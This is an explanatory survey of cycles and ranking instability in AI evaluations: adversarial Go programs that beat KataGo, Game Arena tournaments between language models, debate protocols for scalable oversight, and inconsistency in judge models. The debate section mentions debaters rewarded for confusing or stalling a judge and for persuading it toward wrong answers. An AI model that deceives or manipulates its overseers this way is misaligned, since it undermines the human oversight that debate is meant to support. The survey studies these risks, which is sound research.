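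An exploiter does much the same job as the Go adversary, except that its discoveries feed back into training. A league might therefore fix KataGo, and Wang and colleagues suggest it as one possibility, though it would need more computing. But a league protects only against the kinds of strategy that its exploiters find, and in the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, each new attacker found one variation out of a vast number.

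More recent work on self-play also distinguishes winning from being hard to beat. *GARIP* (2026) tests a training method that keeps a program close to a running average of its past behaviour. It measures robustness by freezing the finished program and training a new opponent against it, much as Wang and colleagues did. In a simple two-player game about collecting coins, this method and a similar one, R-NaD, were far more robust than plain self-play. In another experiment, however, the plain self-play program beat both in direct matches, winning 59% of 2,048 games against one and 67% of 2,048 against the other. A head-to-head ranking would put plain self-play first in that experiment, but the result doesn't show which program a purpose-trained opponent could beat most easily.

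### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles in games such as Go and StarCraft are most common among strategies of middling strength. They pictured the strategies as a spinning top, where height represents overall strength and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. The top is narrow at both ends because few distinct strategies are extremely bad or nearly perfect. There are many ways to be fairly good, with different strengths and weaknesses, and many of these strategies beat one another in loops.

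Every member of a cycle beats someone and loses to someone, so a cycle cannot include a perfect player that nobody beats or a player so bad that it beats nobody. Between these two ends, large cycles are possible because the games have many moves. Strategies can use harmless early moves to identify each other and then play on to win or lose according to any pattern, including a long cycle. The longer a game stays undecided, the larger the cycles it can contain. Such strategies are artificial, since they are designed to lose some games, but they prove that large cycles exist in these games.

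Czarnecki and colleagues find the layers in a real table of results by repeatedly computing a Nash equilibrium, the mixture of agents that no agent in the table beats on average. They call the members of this mixture the top layer, remove them and repeat the calculation with the rest. If A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D, then A, B and C make up the top layer and D the next one. This method ranks groups and does not order agents in the same cycle.

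Under the hypothesis, an agent in the wide middle should need a varied set of opponents during training. If it faces only one or two, it can keep changing style without getting stronger. Once past this region, it should need fewer opponents because there are fewer cycles to get caught in. This prediction was also encouraging for evaluators, since it implied that rankings would become more trustworthy as systems improved.

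Wang and colleagues offer the Go result as evidence against the claim that results should be mostly transitive among very strong players. KataGo is far above any human at normal play, yet it loses to an adversarial program that loses to a novice, and KataGo would beat that novice. If the table contains only these three players, the layer calculation puts them all in the top layer.

A similar cycle probably exists among skilled players, so intransitivity is not limited to contests involving a player as weak as the adversary. The expert who used the ring attack beat KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and those professionals would presumably beat the expert in a normal game.

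A better defence of the hypothesis is that KataGo isn't near the top. A perfect Go player would never lose a ring of stones in this way, so KataGo may still be in the wide part of the shape despite its record against humans. This fits all the experimental results, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful in practice, because nobody can tell from a program's wins against ordinary opponents whether it has reached the narrow part. KataGo came out in 2019, and many players used it as a playing partner and for analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses until they trained a program to look for them.

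### Language models in Game Arena

The largest recent set of results comes from Game Arena, the Google platform described earlier. The paper *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) reports full round robins in three games, so every model entered in a game played all the others. The models were those that five leading developers offered in February 2026.

Each pair of models played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of two-player poker. In the third game, Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. The other six are villagers, who try to identify the werewolves through discussion and voting before the werewolves kill too many villagers. The models played 31,472 games of Werewolf.

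The poker column below shows average winnings per 100 hands in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets. The other two columns show Elo ratings, with the weakest model set to zero. A dash means the model did not take part.

| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 | 124 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 122 |
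| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 39 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

The models' ranking depends heavily on the game. Gemini 3 Pro leads in chess and Werewolf but finishes eighth of ten in poker, which GPT-5.2 wins. Claude Opus 4.5 is near the bottom in chess but fourth in the other two games. Noise cannot explain differences this large. In poker, the 95% confidence interval is −19 to −11 for Gemini 3 Pro and 40 to 54 for GPT-5.2.

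Changes of order between games are not cycles, because each game could have a perfectly consistent ranking of its own. They could still create a cycle if an evaluator combined the games by majority, counting one model as better when it ranks higher in at least two of the three. For the eight models that played all three games, that rule happens to give a consistent order, with Gemini 3 Pro first and GPT-5 mini last. (A later section looks at how often one model is at least as good as another in every game.)

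### Chess: large gaps and few games

In chess, the gaps between groups of models are large enough to make a cycle across groups unlikely. Gemini 3 Flash is 288 points above o3, for example, so it is predicted to win 84% of their games. A second version of the tournament started each game from one of 20 common openings, because the models had all favoured the Sicilian Defence when left to choose. The ranking stayed the same except that Gemini 3 Flash moved narrowly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

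Forty games per pair are too few to tell whether closely rated models form a cycle. If few games are draws, the margin of error on an even pairing is about 15 percentage points. A model would therefore need to win roughly 65% of the games to be clearly better, which corresponds to a lead of about 110 rating points. Gemini 3 Pro and Flash are rated much closer together than that, as are o3 and GPT-5.2. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku span 114 points, so their direct games could easily show a false cycle or hide a real one.

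### Poker: matches and chips give different orders

Luck plays a large part in poker, but the tournament's design reduces its effect. The models played episodes of 100 hands, and each sequence of cards came up twice, with the players swapping seats and cards the second time. Within an episode, each model could read the full history of earlier hands, including the opponent's hidden cards, and adapt to the opponent's habits. This makes the tournament a realistic test of poker skill, but it also allows results to depend on which models play each other.

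The paper reports both chips won and the share of matches won, and the two measures can rank players very differently. GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. Yet over the whole tournament it lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, close to the 100 that a player has at the start of each hand, while Gemini 3 Pro lost only 15.2. A player can win most matches and still lose chips overall if its losses are larger than its wins. For example, a player who wins 65 matches by 20 big blinds each and loses 35 by 60 each ends up 800 big blinds behind.

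Grok 4 shows the reverse pattern. It came third in chips but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of matches. Winnings across the ten models add up to zero, and GPT-5 mini accounts for about two-thirds of the chips lost by the four models that finished with a net loss. A model's place in the chip ranking therefore depends a good deal on how much it won from GPT-5 mini.

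Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do not report a test for cycles in poker, but the match results they discuss limit which models could form one. GPT-5.2 beat all nine opponents, with win rates from 57% to 76%, so it cannot be in a cycle. o3 cannot be in one either, because it lost only to GPT-5.2 and split its matches evenly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ten models form 120 possible sets of three, and 56 remain after excluding these two models.

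GPT-5 mini is the most likely member of a cycle, because it beat both Gemini models and lost to the other seven. If Gemini 3 Pro beat DeepSeek V3.2, for example, there is a cycle in which GPT-5 mini beats Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro beats DeepSeek, and DeepSeek beats GPT-5 mini. There is also a cycle if either Gemini model beat Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet. GPT-5 mini is in no cycle only if neither Gemini model beat any of those seven.

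Such a poor record would be surprising for Gemini 3 Flash, which finished sixth with a small profit, but it is possible because a cautious player can lose many matches narrowly and win a few by a lot. It would also fit Grok 4's three winning records, which, leaving aside exact ties, would then be against GPT-5 mini and the two Gemini models. The reported results are therefore consistent with either answer. The two Gemini models' ten win rates against those five opponents would settle the question.

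Three stronger players also came close to forming a cycle. To the nearest percentage point, o3 won 52% of its matches against Claude Opus, Opus won 59% against Claude Sonnet, and o3 and Sonnet won 50% each. The Bradley-Terry model would predict from the first two results that o3 beats Sonnet 61% of the time. If Sonnet had done very slightly better against o3, the three would have formed a cycle.

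An apparent cycle would have been weak evidence of a real one, because the 20,000 hands per pair make up only 200 episodes. If a "match" means one episode, the margin of error on each win rate is about seven percentage points, so a 52% result is compatible with either player being better. GPT-5 mini's 65% win rate against Gemini 3 Pro is well outside that margin, but its 55% against Gemini 3 Flash is within it.

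### Werewolf: a direct test for cycles

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report a test for cycles in only one of the three games, Werewolf. Because Werewolf is a team game, they first converted its results into pairwise comparisons. They counted a win for one model over another whenever it did better in the same game, typically because its team won and the other model's team lost. They then drew an arrow from each model to every model over which it had more wins than losses.

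The arrows among the eight models formed no cycle. The resulting order was Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 4 and GPT-5 mini. Elo ratings, two voting methods and the platform's official rating all produced the same order. The official rating gives more weight to the roles that best distinguish the models.

To see how much this depended on chance, the researchers used bootstrap resampling. They drew 31,472 games at random from the original set, allowing the same game to appear more than once, and counted the cycles in the new sample. Over 1,000 such samples, the average was 0.047 cycles, so no more than about 5% of the samples contained one.

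With only 1,000 games per sample, the average rose to 2.048 cyclic sets of three. These are false cycles of the kind explained in the previous section, since the full data contain none. Even so, they are far fewer than the 14 that chance would produce on average if all eight models were equally good.

The models most likely to change places have similar ratings. Gemini 3 Flash is only 2 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.2, so its expected win rate against GPT-5.2 is barely above 50%. Claude Opus is 12 points behind GPT-5.2. In the bootstrap samples, GPT-5.2 ranked anywhere from second to fourth. The evidence against a cycle is therefore good for the field as a whole but weaker for these three models.

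The structure of Werewolf also makes cycles less likely. Two models on opposite teams share the game with six other players, and the comparisons average over all roles and teammates. If one model is especially good at seeing through another's lies, much of that advantage disappears in the average. The researchers also compared pairs of models as teams, which might have revealed more complicated patterns, but 48% of the possible comparisons had no data, and the results were too close to interpret.

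None of the models in Game Arena was trained to beat a particular opponent. The results are good evidence of how general-purpose models perform against one another, but not of how they would perform against an opponent trained to beat them. KataGo's record against ordinary players would have looked just as orderly before 2022.

### Other tournaments between language models

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention several other contests, but these provide less evidence. In PokerBattle, a 2025 online event, nine language models played about 3,800 hands each, compared with 180,000 per model in Game Arena, so even a complete table of its results could hardly show whether three closely matched models form a cycle. MindGames, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, had a narrower scope than Game Arena, with four games that require players to reason about what others know and intend.

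## Debates between language models

In a debate test, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Unlike a win in a game, a debate win shows only that a model persuaded a particular judge while arguing a particular side. Evaluators still turn these wins into ratings, using methods similar to those used for chess games and Arena votes.

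### Why honest argument might win

Debate between AI systems began as a proposal for supervising systems whose work people cannot check directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described a game in which two agents state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors.

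One of their examples shows how a judge could settle a question whose answer would take far too long to check directly. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes are below a million. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

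The general argument rests on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will be honest at a Nash equilibrium, and self-play will reach that equilibrium and stay there. They also warn that training could fail because debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then start losing to them. Self-play can cycle in the same way in rock-paper-scissors.

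The judge must also be able to assess the last statement correctly. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, found that even very simple debates can reward a debater for confusing the judge or stalling. Debaters also have limited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the original scheme could require the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps, and designed protocols that need far fewer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore requires honesty to win at equilibrium for debaters with realistic computing limits.

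According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), an earlier protocol called prover-estimator debate guarantees only that some reply beats each dishonest strategy, and the right reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. A debater that can refute one kind of false argument might then lose to another kind, which makes cycles possible. The paper's newer protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, so an honest debater with the correct answer wins almost regardless of what its opponent does.

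### How Khan and colleagues rated debaters

Several later tournaments borrow their methods from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Its strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, so as a measure of what models can do, the study is now mainly of historical interest. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. They argued for three rounds about a question with two possible answers, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the story.

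The language-model judge chose correctly 48% of the time without help, about as often as by guessing, 54% when a single adviser argued for one of the answers, and 76% with a debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88% in the same three conditions. These gains depended on the debaters having information that the judge lacked. When the researchers instead had GPT-4 debate ordinary test questions before a weaker judge, Claude 2, the judge's accuracy did not improve.

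Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four base models. Some wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Others revised their arguments in response to criticism. Each pair that met argued 291 questions from both sides, and the judge read every debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. The researchers averaged these results into one win rate per pair and fitted Elo ratings to the win rates.

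Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on different questions. The judge picked the correct answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings. But when a single adviser argued without an opponent, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate.

### Skill and side

One rating per debater leaves out which answer it had to defend. Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive with the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. They therefore also gave each debater two ratings, one for arguing the correct answer and one for arguing the incorrect answer. If A's correct-side rating is c and B's incorrect-side rating is w, then

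P(A wins with the correct answer) = 1 / (1 + 10^((w − c)/400))

Ignoring which side each debater argued can produce a cycle even when all the debaters are equally skilled. Suppose arguing the correct side gives a 100-point rating advantage. If A argues the correct side against B, B against C, and C against A, each wins 64% of its debates against the next.

Swapping sides removes this problem. A's average win rate over both sides exceeds half exactly when A beats B more often when arguing for the correct answer than B beats A when arguing for it. Under the formula above, that happens when A's two ratings add up to more than B's. These sums put all debaters in order, so no cycle can occur. If side-swapped results still contain a real cycle, something other than these two ratings must be causing it, such as how particular debaters argue against each other.

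But swapping sides shrinks the measured difference in skill when the side matters a lot. Suppose A's two ratings are each 100 points above B's, and the correct side has a 400-point advantage between equal debaters. A wins 95% of debates when it has the correct answer and 15% when it does not, for an average of 55%. Without any advantage for the correct side, the same difference in skill would give 64%. In the extreme case, the correct answer always wins, so every debater scores exactly 50% and the scores cannot be used to rank them.

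A side can be easier to argue because it is true or because the debater already believes it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) finds that models argue better for positions that match their own beliefs, and it fits each debater one rating for sides that agree with its initial view and another for sides that disagree. Two models with different beliefs may therefore find different sides of the same question easier to argue.

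### The judge is part of the measurement

Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to three judges. The table shows the first debater's win rate in three of the 40 matches.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 (revised after criticism) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (single draft) | 86.5% | 78.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 16 drafts) against Claude 2.1 (single draft) | 42.3% | 49.7% | 52.7% |
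| Claude 2.1 (best of 4 drafts, then revised) against Claude 2.1 (best of 8 drafts) | 49.1% | 53.0% | 56.0% |

The judges agree on the winner of the first match but not on the margin, which is 323 Elo points based on GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts and 151 based on GPT-3.5-Turbo's. In the other two matches, they disagree on the winner. This happened in seven of the 40 matches, and most of those seven were close.

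The final rankings moved too. The Claude 2.1 variant that chose from 16 drafts came fourth with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues suggest a likely reason, which is that GPT-4-Turbo had also selected the drafts. The debater was using arguments that suited GPT-4-Turbo's taste, and other judges had different tastes. (A judge can also be inconsistent with itself, a problem that the next section covers.)

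Newer judges differ in whether debate helps them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weaker judges deciding how to reward a stronger model's answers. But in one setting of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. A debate rating is therefore incomplete without identifying the judge.

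### Styles that clash

Even when the judge stays the same and the debaters swap sides, a style could work against one opponent and fail against another. For example, three debaters might each have a limit of 150 words per turn. The first makes many small claims. The second checks every claim carefully, so it runs out of words and loses to the first. The third ignores the small claims and relies on one striking quotation, which the judge finds clearer than the first debater's list, so the third beats the first. But the second has enough words to rebut a single quotation, so it beats the third. These results would form a cycle even though no debater's skill had changed.

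A rating system that gives each debater a single number cannot represent cycles. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) also derives that number from the model's general ability. The rating stays flat while models are too weak to debate, rises with ability, and levels off once they have mastered the task. This may be a good approximation, but it rules out cycles by assumption.

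### What the published results show

There is little direct evidence about cycles in debate. Few tournaments publish a full table of head-to-head results, and the main ones were designed to rank debaters, not to look for cycles.

Khan and colleagues list every win rate they measured, but only 40 of the 190 possible pairs of debaters met, because their Swiss-style tournament paired each debater with the closest-ranked opponent it had not yet faced. Of the 1,140 possible sets of three debaters, only nine played all three matches. None of the nine forms a cycle under any of the three judges, whereas deciding the matches by coin toss would produce about two cycles on average.

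The nine sets also fit the Bradley-Terry model well. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the results of first against second and second against third predict the result of first against third to within four percentage points in all nine sets. But seven of the sets contain only variants of one base model, and the other two each combine two variants of one model with a different model, so there is little opportunity for clashing styles to show. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also uses Swiss pairing, which again leaves many pairs unplayed.

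*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) provides the fullest evidence, from a round-robin tournament between 11 models. In each debate, one model defended the official answer to an exam question, and the other proposed and defended a different answer. Each pair debated 50 questions twice, swapping roles, for 5,500 debates in all. Cao and Zhao report one marginal violation of transitivity in the combined results, and none in a separate test of several open-source models on harder science questions.

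This is good evidence against large cycles among those models, but weaker evidence against small ones. With 100 debates per pair, the margin of error on an even match is about 10 percentage points, so the one violation could easily be noise, and the tournament could easily have missed a real cycle among closely matched models. Cao and Zhao also found a few minor cycles when they analyzed each role separately. Those are harder to interpret, because two models can each win most of their debates against the other when defending the official answer.

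The debates and the exam ranked the models similarly but not identically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best exam score, but DeepSeek V3 won more debates, with 759 wins to Claude's 718 out of a possible 1,000. GPT-4o, which also served as the judge, was third in the exam and fifth in debate. Each model had to argue against the official answer in half of its debates, so its total measures its ability to argue persuasively for a wrong answer as well as to defend a right one.

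Based on these orderly results, Cao and Zhao argue that a new model needs to debate only a few of the reference models, because if it beats model A and loses to model B, its ability lies between theirs. This is reasonable for models like the 11 they tested. But a search that started in the middle of a list of Go players would have placed the adversary from the previous section among the novices without testing it against KataGo.

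Smaller studies add little evidence about intransitivity. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* describes a complete tournament between four models, but its statistical test compares the fitted ratings with the assumption that every debate is a coin toss. Passing that test shows that the models differ in strength, but not that one rating per model is enough to describe the results. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B argue 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Because the model took part in every debate, no three participants all met one another, so no cycle could appear.

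The most suggestive result concerns styles of argument rather than models. *Debate to Deceive* (2026) compared three fixed rhetorical strategies and attributes 87% of the variation in their results to the cyclic component. A share that large implies that the observed win rates form a cycle, but three equally good strategies would produce a share at least that large by chance about 7% of the time. The result hints that styles of argument can form cycles, but there is no firm demonstration of a cycle between language models in debate.

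### An experiment that could find a cycle

Evaluators could run a fairly simple experiment to determine whether debate results are intransitive for a given set of models. They would choose three debaters in advance, preferably with different base models and noticeably different styles. Every pair would debate the same new questions, with each model arguing both sides, before one judge who did not know which model was which.

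If the three models formed a cycle with true win rates of 60%, about 240 independent debates per pair would give an 80% chance of confirming it at the usual 5% error rate. At 55%, it would take about 960. Two debates on the same question are not independent, so the analysis should treat each question as one unit and combine the results from both sides.

Researchers could repeat the experiment with a second judge to check whether the cycle depended on the first judge's preferences, and with a second set of questions to check whether it depended on the topics. In a more demanding version, they would follow the Go research by training a debater against one strong model and then testing it against weaker ones. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Cao and Zhao included such a debater.

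## Verdicts of model judges and human voters

Cycles in judgments of which of two answers is better can arise in two ways. A single judge may be inconsistent, preferring answer A to B, B to C and C to A. Many judges may also produce a cycle when they vote, even if each of them ranks the answers consistently. More care might make a single judge consistent, but it would not remove a cycle that comes from real disagreement among voters.

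### A judge that contradicts itself

The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a judge model to compare each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model, then ranks the models by win rate. This method assumes that a different baseline would give much the same ranking. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 20 models and two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

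For each pair of answers, the judge gave a probability that one was better than the other. The researchers asked twice with the answers in each order and averaged the results. The table gives the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models violated transitivity.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (two wide gaps in quality) | 3.98% | 21.37% |
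| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (wide gap, then narrow) | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (narrow gap, then wide) | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (two narrow gaps) | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair among three models would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than chance. Its cycle rate hardly changed with how closely matched the models were, which fits the researchers' suggestion that it could not tell the answers apart. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles much less often, and did so most often when the three models were closely matched.

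These counts don't measure how large each violation of transitivity is. If the judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, giving A a 49% chance against C counts the same as giving it no chance. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how far each probability was from the one the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the other two. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, this measure was again highest for the three closely matched models.

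### How the order of presentation creates cycles

Part of the inconsistency comes from position bias. Suppose three answers, A, B and C, are equally good and the judge always picks the one shown first. If the evaluator shows A before B, B before C and C before A, the verdicts form a cycle caused entirely by the order of presentation.

Xu and colleagues checked whether any of the three verdicts on each instruction flipped when the two answers swapped order. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, at least one verdict flipped on more than 96% of instructions. Cycles were far more common where a verdict flipped, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced some where none did, so position bias cannot fully explain them. The researchers suggest that the judge's criteria can lead to cycles when the answers are close in quality. A judge might, for example, prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for completeness and C to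 A for clarity.

Averaging over both presentation orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cyclic cases by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random. It didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo. Cancelling that judge's strong position bias left many of its preferences close to 50%, so tiny differences determined which answer it preferred. Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict reduced position bias but increased cycles. Allowing ties increased both, and a checklist of criteria helped slightly.

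### No cycles between models, but unstable ranks

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycle among the 20 models. A few cycles did appear when they showed it each pair in only one order, chosen at random. They suspect that averaging removes cycles because the many consistent verdicts outweigh the few cyclic ones. Cycles on different instructions can also cancel out if they run in opposite directions.

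The ranking still depended on the baseline. The researchers made 20 rankings, using each model in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them. On average, two rankings agreed on the rank of 61% of the models.

One set of three models shows how this can happen without a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo, which was both a contestant and the judge, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. Under Bradley-Terry, two evenly matched models should do equally well against a third, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68%. Both models beat Claude 3 Opus, so the results fail only the additivity test. But an evaluator who used GPT-4o as the baseline would rate GPT-4-Turbo as its equal, while one who used Claude 3 Opus would rate GPT-4-Turbo about 33 Elo points above GPT-4o.

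Exact rank is a strict standard, though, because closely matched models will sometimes swap places by chance on any finite set of instructions, and whenever one model moves up, another has to move down. Some of the reshuffling would therefore have happened even with a perfectly consistent judge.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round robin, summarised with Bradley-Terry scores. After correction for the judge's bias towards long answers, this raised Kendall's correlation with Arena's ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. For 20 models, that means the number of pairs ordered differently from Arena's ranking fell from 17 out of 190 with a fixed baseline to 13 with the round robin. The gain is modest, and Arena also ranks models by Bradley-Terry scores, so agreement with its ranking cannot show that a single order exists.

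A round robin spreads the effect of one odd pairing over many opponents, but the judge is as inconsistent as before, and the scores still depend on which models are in the pool. In a pool of 20, it also requires 19 pairings for a new model, while AlpacaEval requires one. Another scheme in the same paper chooses opponents close to the model's estimated strength. It requires only five pairings and gives nearly the same results as the round robin.

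### Newer judges

Both of those judges are old by 2026 standards, but newer ones still produce cycles. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) used GPT-5 and a smaller open model, M-Prometheus-14B, to judge 20 models on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test. GPT-5.2 wrote four paraphrases of each question, making 400 versions including the originals. For each version, the judge compared all 190 pairs of models, and the researchers counted the cycles. Versions that produced more cycles tended to give rankings further from Arena's.

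In each of the test's eight categories, they then kept the 25 of 50 versions with the fewest cycles and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to those. This filtering raised the average rank correlation with Arena from 0.86 to 0.89 with GPT-5 as judge, and from 0.83 to 0.86 with Prometheus. For each judge, the correlation rose in only five of the eight categories.

Filtering makes sense if there is a true order and the cycles are mistakes. If a judge's preferences were cyclic, the filter would remove the evidence of this, and Huang, Sun and Yang say the result would be only the closest transitive approximation. A judge that consistently prefers long answers would pass the filter, because a constant bonus for length creates no cycles. GPT-5 judged each pair with a single prompt, while Prometheus judged it in both orders, so some of GPT-5's cycles may come from position bias.

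Position bias was severe among the open models used as judges in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026). Across the four model families tested, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. A judge guessing at random would reverse half of its verdicts, so the higher figure means that these judges systematically favoured a position.

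Few cycles remain if an evaluator keeps only the verdicts that stay the same when the two items are shown in the opposite order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), at most 1.7% of the sets of three whose verdicts all passed this test formed cycles. But in one result only 117 of 800 sets passed, and finding no cycles among 117 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

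It is less clear whether inconsistency keeps falling as judges improve. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) sums up earlier research as finding that weaker judges are less transitive, which matches the large difference between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), however, cites work in which greater ability did not steadily reduce inconsistency. In the same work, 85–90% of the violations involved ties. A judge might call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and yet prefer A to C. That is not a cycle, and even a careful judge could do it if the two smaller differences were too slight to notice. (A later section takes up this problem.)

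Different studies also count different things, so their rates are hard to compare. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% "non-transitivity" for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, far above GPT-4-Turbo's 4–8%, but its figure is the share of answers that belong to some inconsistent cluster, with ties included. Suppose a judge ranks 14 answers in a consistent order, except that it prefers the last to the first. All 14 then belong to one cluster, so this measure gives 100%, although only 12 of the 364 possible sets of three (about 3%) form a cycle.

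### Consistent voters and a cyclic majority

Voters' combined preferences can form a cycle even if no individual voter contradicts themselves. Suppose a chatbot's users fall into three groups, each of which ranks models A, B and C in a different order.

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

A beats B with 65% of the vote (users in the first and third rows), B beats C with 75% (the first and second), and C beats A with 60% (the second and third). This cycle is known as the Condorcet paradox. With these three orders, it occurs whenever each group makes up less than half of the users.

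The groups could also be three kinds of request, such as code, translation and fiction, if the models rank in a different order for each kind. The same person might then vote in all three rows without being inconsistent.

Users can disagree without the majority's preferences forming a cycle. If they differ only in how long they like an answer to be, and each prefers the model that comes closest to their ideal length, the majority's order is transitive, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. But if each member of a large crowd ranked three models at random, the majority's preferences would form a cycle about 9% of the time.

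Cycles produced by the Condorcet paradox are also limited in strength. The three win rates cannot add up to more than 200%, for the same reason as with the dice described earlier, and the example above reaches that limit. If the same mix of users and requests decides every pairing and the total still exceeds 200%, some voters must be contradicting themselves. A total below 200% could come from either the paradox or voters contradicting themselves.

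A single model can also choose as if it combined several voters with different rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to choose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, such as picking the funnier joke or the larger city. They varied the wording and the order of presentation. In nearly every case, the inconsistencies were too large to be explained by random noise around a single ranking, even when the researchers kept the wording and presentation order fixed.

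In a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent orders often predicted such choices better than one order did, as if the model drew one of the orders at random each time it answered. Gemma 4 31B needed only one order for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes. The mixture describes the model's choices and does not establish what happens inside it, but it suggests that some apparent self-contradiction is a Condorcet paradox within one judge.

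If cyclic preferences were a large part of what people want from chatbots, models of human preference should improve noticeably when they can represent cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that adding a cyclic component improved results on a standard test by only 1.23 percentage points.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

The Condorcet paradox would matter most for Arena (formerly LMArena), because its leaderboard combines votes from a very mixed public. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to those votes with a few adjustments.

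Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, so a hundred ties look the same as fifty wins each. Ameli and colleagues tried two standard statistical models that treat ties as a separate outcome, but these mispredicted ties by more than 10%. A more flexible version, in which the chance of a tie depends on the pair being compared, reduced the error about a hundredfold.

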